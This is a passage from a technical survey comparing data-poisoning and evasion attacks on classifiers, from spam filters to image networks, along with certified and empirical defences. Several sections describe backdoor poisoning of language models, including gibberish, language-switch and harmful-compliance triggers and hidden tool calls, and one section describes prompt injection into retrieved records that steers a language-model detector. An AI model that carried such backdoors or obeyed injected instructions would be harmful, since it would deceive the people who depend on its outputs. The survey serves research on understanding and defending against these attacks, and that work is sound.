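One of Gu and colleagues' experiments goes beyond poisoning as defined here. In it, a user downloads the poisoned US network and retrains its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The yellow square still lowered the retrained network's accuracy, from 74.9% to 61.6%. Gu and colleagues then strengthened the backdoor by finding the neurons in the US network that respond to the square and multiplying their input weights by 20. After the same retraining, the Swedish network correctly classified only 45.1% of signs with the square and 68.3% of signs without it. The multiplication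 changed the parameters directly, so inspecting the training data would not have revealed it.

An outsider who controls neither the training nor the labels can also plant a backdoor. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) considers companies that train on files from shared threat-intelligence platforms, where antivirus products supply the labels. The attacker puts a hidden mark into harmless programs and submits them to the platforms. The antivirus products correctly label them harmless, which makes this clean-label poisoning. Once a company has trained on these files, the attacker releases malware with the same mark so that the classifier will mistake it for a harmless program.

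### How much poison a backdoor needs

A spammer could plant a backdoor in the small spam filter with a nonsense token such as "qzx7", which occurs in no genuine mail. Suppose the spammer gets ten harmless mails containing "qzx7" into the training set as legitimate mail, which increases the legitimate class to 510. The weight of the token is then ln((1/500) / (11/510)) = −2.38, while the weight of "watch" barely changes, to +2.32. A watch advertisement with "qzx7" scores −0.06 and gets through, while the filter still blocks advertisements without it. This attack takes ten mails, compared with the 300 it took to get all watch advertisements through.

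The difference grows with the training set. Suppose the owner trains on 50,000 mails of each class, and "watch" and "meeting" appear at the same rates as before. Ten mails are still enough for the backdoor, because none of the additional genuine mails contains "qzx7". Neutralising "watch" now takes nearly 30,000 mails, because the poisoned mails have to outweigh 100 times as much genuine evidence. In this filter, an attack on an ordinary word needs a fixed share of the data, while the number of poisoned mails needed for the backdoor stays the same however large the training set is.

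*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in language models, which produce text by predicting one token at a time. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They followed a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on about 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

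Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing each token from 50 equally likely ones. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

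Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison with other behaviours. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples were needed.

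Some backdoors need more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to train a language model to make hidden calls to software tools. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share here too, but the amount of clean data varied only by a factor of four. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally apply afterwards. In their language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

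A fixed number is also not enough for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with different shares of poison and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

relative increase in perplexity ≈ C · (share of poison)^a

Halder and colleagues prove that if the training loss depends smoothly on the share of poison and has a well-defined minimum, the exponent a should generally be 2, so doubling a small share would quadruple the damage. But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and changed with model size and the length of training. They suggest this is because rare examples contain much of the useful information in language data. This kind of damage depends on the share of poison, as in the attack on "watch".

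### From language models to classifiers

The 72 models generate text, so they give no number for spam filters or image classifiers. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) comes closer because it attacks models that learn to match images with captions, and people also use these models to classify images. With a fixed share of poison, the attack's success rose as the dataset grew, then levelled off. If only the share mattered, the size of the dataset should have made no difference.

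Simple classifiers are vulnerable to backdoors too. Khan and Abusaqer planted them in logistic regression, linear SVMs and random forests, and the attacks succeeded 96.7% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary MNIST images changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. Random wrong labels had hardly affected the random forest, but its backdoor worked every time on MNIST.

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, give a calculation that helps explain why so little poison can be enough. Let ρ be the share of poisoned examples, p(x) the density of clean inputs at a point x (how common they are there), and q(x) the density of inputs with the trigger. Suppose that clean inputs at x never belong to the attacker's desired class. The best possible classifier for the poisoned data then gives that class the probability

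ρ · q(x) / ((1 − ρ) · p(x) + ρ · q(x))

With 1% poison, the formula gives 1% where clean and triggered inputs are equally dense and 91% where clean inputs are 1,000 times less dense than triggered ones. Where clean inputs never occur, it gives 100%, however small ρ is. The formula assumes unlimited data, so it does not give the number of examples a real classifier needs to learn the trigger. But it shows why adding clean data does not necessarily dilute a backdoor.

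Wang and colleagues used this result to design triggers that move each image into a region where clean images are rare. On MNIST, CIFAR-10, a traffic-sign dataset and a small version of ImageNet, their attack succeeded more than 99% of the time before any defence. Victims can try to erase a backdoor by training the network further on clean images. After this training, the new attack's success rate was still 50 to 85 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier attacks. Wang and colleagues argue that clean images do little to correct the network in regions where they rarely occur.

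The method in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a branch to the network that absorbs the backdoor during training. It reduced the success rate of several older attacks, including BadNets, to nearly 0% in most cases. This does not conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, which are for repairs made after training.

A backdoor changes P_T before training and P_E after it, and calling it poisoning or evasion does not reliably identify a defence. The obvious defence against poisoning is to inspect the training data. The owner of a spam filter can do this, but Gu and colleagues' customer never sees the poisoned images. The obvious defence against evasion is adversarial training, but the evidence that it works against backdoors is mixed. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that it can protect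 against backdoors and easily stops one that slightly warps the image. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises other studies as finding that models hardened against some adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. The findings probably differ because adversarial training covers only the permitted changes, which may include a faint trigger but usually not a yellow square.

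### Evasion attempts that become training data

Suppose the small filter retrains on its own traffic, and a spammer gets 300 watch advertisements past it by adding "meeting" to each. So far the attack is only evasion. Its later effect depends on the messages' labels in the next training set.

| | Weight of "watch" | Weight of "meeting" | Plain watch advertisement | Watch advertisement with "meeting" | Ordinary mail about meetings |
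|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | +2.30 | −3.00 | Blocked | Delivered | Delivered |
| After retraining, all 300 labelled legitimate | 0 | −3.91 | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |
| After retraining, all 300 labelled spam | +2.75 | +0.65 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

If the filter uses its own decisions as training labels, the spammer gets the full effect of the earlier 300-mail poisoning attack, and every poisoning message also advertises watches.

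Correct labels prevent this, but the filter then blocks ordinary mail about meetings as well as both kinds of advertisement. When readers reported only five of the spammer's messages, retraining repaired the filter without this side effect. With 300, the result is the same as in a rogue filter attack, even if the spammer only wanted to sell watches.

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) models the same loop for malware. A classifier retrains on evasive files labelled by another classifier, and τ is the share of those files that are mislabelled. Retraining amounts to adversarial training at τ = 0, where every label is correct, while poisoning is at its maximum at τ = 1, where every file is labelled harmless. The amount of poison in the new data therefore depends on how well evasion transfers between classifiers, since τ rises when more of the evasive files also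 fool the labelling classifier.

Labels can also come from users. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) points out that many services update their classifiers with users' feedback, which an attacker can falsify. Some malware detection systems also include a separate detector for drift, meaning gradual change in the files they receive. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that attacks on the malware classifier work differently against this detector. Testing the classifier alone is therefore not enough to assess the combined system.

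In a retraining loop, the attack changes P_E first and P_T at the next retraining. Making the classifier harder to fool helps, since fewer messages then get through with the wrong label. The owner should also check who supplies the labels and how much one sender can contribute to the training set, but might overlook these checks if the attack is called "evasion".

### Adversarial examples as training data

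In the retraining loop, the attacker sends altered inputs to a classifier that later learns from them. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) skipped the deployment stage and put adversarial examples directly into the training set. They trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images and used projected gradient descent to find small changes that made the network misclassify those images. They kept the original labels, so every image still looked correctly labelled to a person. Then they trained a new network only on the altered images.

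The new network classified only 6.25% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing and 94.56% for a network trained on clean images. Random noise of the same maximum size, 8/255 per colour value, lowered accuracy only to 90.52%, so the direction of the changes matters much more than their size.

Fowl and colleagues explain this with the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues had described. Suppose the attack changes a picture of a dog so that the first network classifies it as a cat. The picture now contains faint patterns typical of cats but is still labeled "dog". The new network learns to associate those patterns with dogs and misclassifies real cats as dogs. When Fowl and colleagues replaced the original labels with the wrong classes that the first network had assigned, accuracy on ordinary images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

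The poisoned network classified 99.99% of its altered training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the clean originals. The originals are in effect adversarial examples for this network, because they differ only slightly from images it classifies correctly.

The attacker also avoids the two-level problem that poisoners usually face, because all the gradients come from one fixed network. However, the attack needs control over almost all the training data. When 10% of the training images were clean, the network reached 85.34% accuracy, slightly more than the 82.30% it reached with the clean images alone. The result therefore does not conflict with the modest damage Lu and colleagues achieved by adding 3% poison. Fowl and colleagues imagine a social media company that alters all its users' pictures before publishing them, so that other companies cannot train on them.

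By the two questions, this is poisoning alone, since the attacker changes P_T before training and leaves the test images as they are. Yet the most effective defence tested was adversarial training, which developers use against evasion. Against a version of the attack that steered each class towards one particular wrong class, it restored accuracy to 83.01%, while no other defence got above 24.61%. Adversarial training suits this attack because every clean image lies within 8/255 of its altered copy. A network that learns to give the same answer to everything within that distance also learns the right answer for the clean image. But adversarial training itself lowers accuracy, as it usually does, so it does not fully undo the damage.

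### A store that the classifier reads at deployment

Retrieval-augmented classifiers look up labelled examples each time they classify an input. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, built one for network traffic. It describes each new connection in words, finds the five most similar records in a store of 2,000 labelled connections, and passes them to a language model, which classifies the new connection as benign or as one of nine kinds of attack.

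In the attack that Apurba and colleagues tested, the attacker adds records of real attacks, labeled "benign", to the store from which the system retrieves. The system tends to retrieve these records when a similar attack occurs. The attacker changes neither the language model's parameters nor the traffic. Apurba and colleagues measured performance by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as the system finds more attacks and raises fewer false alarms, and that counts every class equally. The score fell from 0.270 to 0.225 with 10% poison and to 0.167 with 30%. One or two poisoned records had no effect, probably because the other retrieved records outweighed them.

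The system was not good at its task even before its store was corrupted. A conventional classifier based on decision trees scored 0.678 on the same traffic. The experiment therefore shows that a corrupted store can do damage, but gives little evidence of how much performance a good detector would lose.

Neither of the two questions has a clear answer here, because the answers depend on what counts as the classifier. The attacker did not change the data used to train the language model. But if the classifier is the model together with its store, the store is part of its training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier works in much the same way: it trains by storing labelled examples, and adding mislabelled ones is poisoning. If the classifier is the language model alone, the retrieved records are part of its input, which the attacker has changed at deployment. Unlike most poisoning, the attack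 takes effect without retraining, and deleting the records ends it.

The name "poisoning" is at least useful for choosing a defence, since the owner has to check the stored records. Apurba and colleagues' defence compares each record's label with its content and ranks suspicious records lower. But at a 30% poisoning rate, the score was lower with the defence (0.154) than without it (0.167), perhaps because the reordering also displaced useful records.

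Apurba and colleagues also tested an attack on the same store that works more like evasion. They added an instruction to a retrieved record that told the language model to classify the traffic as benign. The instruction changed 35% to 55% of the model's decisions when the model read only that record, but 0.6% to 2.4% when it also read four others. Checking the records' labels would not detect this attack, because the added text can change the decision even when the label is correct.

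### Time, access or mechanism

People usually distinguish poisoning from evasion by when the attack happens, with poisoning at training and evasion at deployment. This works for a classifier that trains once, but it is less helpful for a filter that retrains every night. It fails for a data store that functions like training data but that the attacker corrupts after training.

Mechanism does not separate poisoning from evasion either. Fowl and colleagues used an evasion method to produce poison, and a defence against evasion worked best against it. The two attacks on the retrieval store require the same access but work in different ways.

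Poisoning and evasion are best distinguished by which data the attacker can change. The two questions in the table are about this access, and they have clear answers for backdoors, latent classes and adversarial poisons. They also work for retraining loops if the owner asks them again before each retraining. The retrieval store is ambiguous only because it is a third place an attacker might be able to write to, and a defender can list it separately.

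The access an attack requires determines who can carry it out and which data the defender has to protect, but not which defence will work. The latent-class attack and the attack by Fowl and colleagues both change only the training data. Adversarial training recovers most of the accuracy lost to Fowl and colleagues' attack. The latent-class attack leaves the images unaltered but gives them wrong labels, so training the network to ignore small changes would only make it apply the wrong label more consistently.

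## What can be guaranteed against each attack

When P_T and P_E can differ, the error on held-out data no longer bounds the error in use, so a guarantee needs a different assumption. Guarantees against poisoning usually assume a limit on how much of the training data the adversary controls, and those against evasion usually assume a limit on how far the adversary can change an input. Some guarantees against evasion don't need that limit, but they allow the classifier to return no prediction for some inputs.

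### How much poison any learner can survive

The limit that Kearns and Li proved in 1993 follows from a short argument, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives a version with only two kinds of input. In the earlier example, these are ordinary mail and mail with encrypted attachments, where the encrypted mail makes up a share ε of genuine mail. Two candidate classifiers agree about ordinary mail but give opposite labels to encrypted mail, so whichever one is correct, the other has an error of ε.

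The adversary controls a share β of the training examples and makes all of them encrypted mail with the false label. The training data then contain:

- ordinary mail in the proportion (1 − β) · (1 − ε)
- encrypted mail with the true label in the proportion (1 − β) · ε
- encrypted mail with the false label in the proportion β

True and false labels are equally common when (1 − β) · ε = β, which gives β = ε / (1 + ε), or the 4.8% mentioned earlier for ε = 5%. At that point the training data look the same whichever candidate is correct, so no amount of data or computing power can help. A learner that reliably finds the right answer in one case will reliably be wrong in the other. An adversary with a larger share can use the excess to submit honest examples, so the same limit applies.

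No training method can beat this limit if the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. Blanc (2026) explains in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that ordinary training, which chooses the classifier with the lowest training error, achieves an error of about β / (1 − β), the best possible for such classifiers. Blanc also proves that a classifier that may answer at random can halve this error. In the example, a filter that tosses a coin for each encrypted mail is wrong on half of them whichever label is correct, so its error is 2.5%.

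Randomness probably also explains why sources disagree about Kearns and Li's limit. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives it as 2ε / (1 + 2ε), which is 9.1% for ε = 5%. Setting Blanc's halved error equal to ε and solving for β gives the same formula.

In Kearns and Li's model, the adversary can replace only examples selected at random. A poisoner who has broken into a database can choose which ones to replace, and does more damage. The table applies Blanc's formulas to an adversary who controls 5% of the data.

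| What the adversary can do | Lowest guaranteed error, fixed answers | Lowest guaranteed error, random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a random 5% of the examples | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| See all the examples and replace any 5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| See all the examples and change the labels of any 5% | 10% | 5% |

These are worst cases over all possible distributions. The proofs for fixed answers concentrate the disagreement on a single input that occurs many times in the data. Blanc considers this unrealistic, because a developer could memorise the label of such an input. Blanc also shows that fixed answers can do about as well as random ones when no input is that common.

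### Why clean training data do not limit evasion

A limit on β does not help against evasion. Even with β = 0 and unlimited data, a learner can only make errors rare under P_T, and an evader can search for the inputs that still cause them.

One line of theory therefore assumes that an attacker can make only certain changes to each input. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that a learner can achieve a low worst-case loss for any set of permitted changes if the set of candidate classifiers has a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many inputs the candidates can label in every possible way. But the learner may have to output a classifier outside this set, such as a majority vote among several candidates. Blanc found that achieving the best possible error under poisoning also requires classifiers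 outside the original set.

This result is about what is possible with enough examples. It does not show that any particular neural network is robust, and it assumes that the developer knows S.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the limit on changes to inputs and lets the classifier abstain. The learner receives the labelled training examples and the unlabelled inputs it must judge, which an adversary may have chosen freely. It looks for candidate classifiers that agree on the training data but disagree on the new inputs, and abstains where they disagree. If the correct labels come from a candidate class of finite VC dimension, then with enough data the learner makes few errors on the new inputs and rarely abstains on inputs from P_T.

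This trade-off could be worthwhile for a spam filter. Few training mails contain both "watch" and "meeting", so filters that fit the training data might still disagree about mail that does. The filter could put the spammer's altered advertisement in an "unsure" folder, and most ordinary mail would be unaffected. Abstaining is less useful for a car that cannot read a stop sign, since the attacker may only want the car not to recognise the sign. The method also needs a batch of inputs before it answers, so it suits a filter that sorts mail once an hour better than one that must decide immediately.

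### Voting over parts of the training data

The theoretical limits apply to average error, whereas a certificate covers one prediction. It is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change that prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, produced certificates against poisoning in the following way:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts. The rule uses only the example itself, so adding one example never moves another. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values.
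2. The developer trains a separate classifier on each part. Sorting the data and fixing the random seeds ensures that the same part always produces the same classifier.
3. All k classifiers vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins. A fixed rule breaks ties.

An inserted example ends up in one part, so it can change at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. Apart from ties, the prediction therefore survives

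(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

insertions or deletions. If 1,000 classifiers vote 700 to 300, no 199 insertions or deletions can change the result, and with 200 the vote might be tied. Altering an existing example amounts to deleting it and inserting another, possibly in a different part. The same vote therefore survives only about 100 altered examples.

The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the largest number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

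| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

More parts mean more votes but less data for each classifier. On MNIST, adding parts is worthwhile up to a point. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 made both the accuracy and the guarantee worse. The guarantee for a typical CIFAR-10 image covers only nine training images, or 0.018% of the training set, so it does not cover the known feature collision attack on a fully retrained network, which used 50. The vote is also far less accurate than an ordinary network.

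Levine and Feizi did much better against an attacker who can only flip labels. The images can then be trusted, so every classifier can learn features from all of them and needs its own part of the training set only for the labels. With 1,000 parts, at least half of CIFAR-10 test images were guaranteed to be classified correctly despite 392 flipped labels, and accuracy was 89.0%. This guarantee does not hold against clean-label poisoning, which changes the images.

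The small spam filter shows which attacks such a vote can stop. Suppose its owner divides the 1,000 training mails into 50 parts, each with about ten spam and ten legitimate mails. In a typical division, about 47 of the 50 filters block a watch advertisement. The ten mails that planted the "qzx7" backdoor can reach at most ten parts. The other filters have never seen that token, so at least 37 still block an advertisement containing it. But the attack that made the filter block mail about meetings used 150 mails, enough to reach every part.

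The protection also grows with the amount of data. With 100 times as much mail, split into 5,000 parts of the same size, the vote on the watch advertisement would stay the same with up to about 2,200 added mails, instead of about 22. In the single filter, ten mails were enough to plant the backdoor regardless of the size of the training set.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N / n. If the conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the classifiers learn from as few examples as possible. The difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10 fits the conjecture, because a classifier needs far more data to learn CIFAR-10.

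Recent work has improved the guarantees mainly by reducing the data each classifier needs or by examining each classifier more closely. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) adapts models already trained on images and text. On CIFAR-FS, a benchmark for learning from a few examples, the method's certified accuracy at a poisoning size of 3 was 96%, compared with about 60% for deep partition aggregation. The guarantee covers only the examples used for adaptation, so the developer has to trust the original model.

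*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many flipped labels each classifier can withstand, rather than assuming, as the vote count does, that one is always enough to change a classifier's vote. With this calculation and robust classifiers, splitting the training data into a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into many small ones. The exact calculation works for sufficiently wide neural networks, and extending it to ordinary finite ones remains an open problem. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the vote to networks of linked items, where the main difficulty is assigning each link to a part without letting one poisoned item affect the others.

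### Voting over noisy copies of the input

Voting can also certify a prediction against evasion. In randomised smoothing, a single classifier f votes many times on noisy copies of the same input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add independent normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and return the class that f gives most often. If the winning class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no change with a Euclidean length below

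R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With noise of 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R = 0.25 · (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof starts from the fact that moving the input moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the movement is short, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues show that the winning share falls fastest when f has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. In that case, a movement of length r reduces the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r / σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. In the example, a movement of length 0.3 could reduce the share from 90% to 75% at worst, and reducing it to 50% would take a length of at least 0.64.

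This works for any f, including neural networks far too large for other proof methods. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone. For a linear classifier with two classes, R is exactly the distance to the decision boundary.

Unlike deep partition aggregation, smoothing has to estimate its vote from a sample. Even a unanimous vote from 1,000 noisy copies shows only that the true probability of that answer is at least 99.7%, with 95% confidence. With noise of 0.5, this gives a certified radius of about 1.4. A larger radius requires more samples or more noise, and more noise makes the images harder to classify.

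Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Correct and certified | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.64 allows an attacker to shift every colour value by about 3 steps, less than half the 8 steps allowed in the standard test.

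For this to work, the base classifier must handle noise, so developers can train it on noisy images or remove the noise before classifying. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, achieve state-of-the-art results here without special training. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also trains the classifier on the mistakes such a model makes, which raised certified accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

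*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes a much larger claim. It reports a certified accuracy of 81.0% on CIFAR-10 for image changes whose absolute values add up to at most 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. However, the method replaces the vote with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. Its figures are only as reliable as that approximation, so they are not directly comparable with certificates obtained by sampling the network itself.

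Smoothing can also be applied to training data, with mixed results. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adds random noise to the training labels instead of the input. Levine and Feizi describe another method that adds noise to every training image. On a two-digit version of MNIST, its largest certificate covered a total change equivalent to two pixels across all 13,007 training images. Smoothing works better for a single input because the attacker's whole budget then applies to one image.

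### Screening the training data

Defences without proven guarantees often preserve more accuracy, but an attacker who knows about them may find a way around them. The obvious defence against poisoning is to remove suspicious examples before training.

Barreno and colleagues tested a defence called "reject on negative impact" on SpamBayes. The defence trains one filter on 100 trusted emails and another on the same emails plus a candidate email, then compares the two filters' accuracy on 100 further emails. It repeats this with different samples and rejects the candidate if adding it lowers accuracy much more than adding a typical trusted email does.

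The defence rejected every dictionary attack message, including those made from the Aspell and Usenet word lists. Against the focused attack, it rejected only 7% of the messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. Even then, the filter accepted just 21% of the target emails as legitimate. Barreno and colleagues suggest that the defence does worse against a focused attack because the attack damages one future email, which may not resemble any of the 100 test emails.

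The defence has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. It rejected about 3% of harmless training mail, and the filter correctly classified 95% of legitimate mail instead of 97%, although it caught more spam. Training took about 100 times as long.

Testing messages one at a time can also miss an attack that depends on many messages together. In the small filter, the weight of "meeting" became positive only with the 119th advertisement. Any one of the 150 advertisements, tested alone against the original mail, would have changed no decisions and so passed the test.

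Other defences remove outliers without measuring their effect on accuracy. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five of these in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). Each discarded the 5% of examples in each class that were furthest from the class average, furthest from their nearest neighbours, hardest for a classifier to fit, or most unusual by one of two other measures. Earlier attacks failed against these defences, but Koh and colleagues designed new ones that added 3% poisoned data and got past all five. The attacks raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on a spam-detection dataset and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

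The attack worked partly by placing many copies of the poisoned points in the same place, so that each copy had close neighbours and looked normal. For a support vector machine with two classes, two distinct poisoned points are enough.

Another part was to avoid the two-level problem by working backwards. The attacker first chooses "decoy" parameters w_d, which classify test data badly but fit the training data fairly well. Training settles where the gradients of the loss balance, so the attacker looks for poison that satisfies

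Σ gradient on clean examples at w_d + Σ gradient on poisoned examples at w_d = 0

and that also stays within the limits the defences check. The first sum is fixed, which makes the search much faster. Koh and colleagues needed 27 seconds to raise the error on email to 17% in this way, compared with 286 minutes for an improved gradient attack.

These attackers had the advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and they could choose labels. The defence that discards hard-to-fit examples became much more effective when the defender used a training algorithm or loss function that the attackers didn't expect. Koh and colleagues' attack on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s also hardly raised the error, which agrees with an earlier proof that two of the defences protect that dataset against small amounts of poison. Outlier removal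 can therefore work on some data, but its success against attacks that weren't designed to evade it is weak evidence that it works.

Trusted examples help a defender, but they are hard to obtain. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had correct labels. In the same study, one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones was enough to make one detector worse than guessing. Han and colleagues use a small set of examples that experts have confirmed as either clean or poisoned, and compare the rest of the training data with both groups. On CIFAR-10, their method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks without triggers. It discarded less than 2% of the training data, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. But someone must first find a few of the attacker's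 images, and the results are for known attack methods. Koh and colleagues' experience suggests that poison designed to look unlike the confirmed examples might be harder to detect.

### Adversarial training

The most successful defence against evasion without a proof is adversarial training. It replaces the ordinary training loss with the worst-case loss:

choose w to minimise Σ (maximum over δ in S of loss(f_w(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ))

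In each round, the training program holds the parameters w fixed and uses projected gradient descent to search for the permitted change to each image that most increases the loss. It then adjusts w to reduce the loss on the altered images. If the search takes ten steps, each adjustment needs about 11 gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training.

Adversarial training usually also lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The small spam filter helps explain why. To keep blocking watch advertisements after a spammer adds "meeting", the filter must give "meeting" a weight closer to zero than −2.30. It will then also block a genuine mail that mentions both a meeting and a watch, which the original filter delivered, because that mail and the altered advertisement are the same input to the filter.

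There is no certificate at the end. As Cohen and colleagues note, stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

Koh and colleagues wrote in 2018 that defences such as adversarial training had no counterpart for poisoning. They reasoned that an evasion attack depends only on the model's learned parameters, whereas a poisoning attack depends on the entire training set. A trainer can therefore easily simulate evasion in every round of training, but simulating poisoning seems to require a full training run each time.

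Two papers from 2021 show that this is too pessimistic. Tao, Feng and colleagues, in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, consider a poisoner who slightly alters training inputs but leaves their correct labels alone. If x is a clean input and x′ its poisoned version, at most r away, then

loss at x ≤ maximum over all changes δ of size up to r of loss at x′ + δ

because x is one of the points the maximum covers. Averaged over the training set, the right-hand side is what adversarial training minimises, so making it small also makes the loss on the original clean data small. Ordinary adversarial training is therefore a defence against this kind of poisoning, and the inequality explains why it recovered most of the accuracy lost to Fowl and colleagues' attack.

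Geiping, Fowl and colleagues developed a more direct counterpart in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. They create poisoned examples during training and add them to the training batches, so that the network becomes less sensitive to them. The method covers targeted attacks and backdoors. It approximates the poison for the network's current state, which avoids a full training run for each simulated attack.

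Koh and colleagues' claim is still somewhat convincing for the attackers they studied, who insert new points with labels of their choice. Tao and colleagues' inequality does not apply to inserted points, because they have no clean version nearby. No proof supports Geiping and colleagues' method, and its protection depends on whether the simulated poison resembles the real attack.

### When a defence meets the other attack

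Most certificates cover only the attack they were designed for. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any classifier, including a poisoned one. If a poisoned network classifies the target airplane as a frog on 90% of noisy copies, smoothing certifies that wrong label within the same radius of 0.64. Deep partition aggregation certifies against poisoning but not against evasion. Its classifiers all learn the same task, so an altered input that one misclassifies may well be misclassified by most of the others.

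A backdoor can exploit both gaps, because the attacker changes the training data and the input. Deep partition aggregation can certify an image that already contains the trigger, but its certificate for the original image doesn't extend to the altered one. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) calculates joint certificates that cover changes to both the training data and the input. It combines partition voting and noise on the training images with differentially private training, which adds noise to each update so that no single example has much influence on the result. The paper demonstrates these certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are small datasets by current standards.

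Defences can also interfere with each other. Adversarial training has a mixed record against backdoors, and screening the training data can slow recovery from evasion. When spammers change their messages, the filter has to learn from correctly labelled examples of the new spam. Barreno and colleagues warn that their rejection test may discard these examples because they differ from earlier spam and resemble some legitimate mail. They could not say how often this would happen. The owner of a filter that retrains nightly could check by measuring how much of the spam reported by readers reaches the training set.

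## The two attacks in deployed systems and in law

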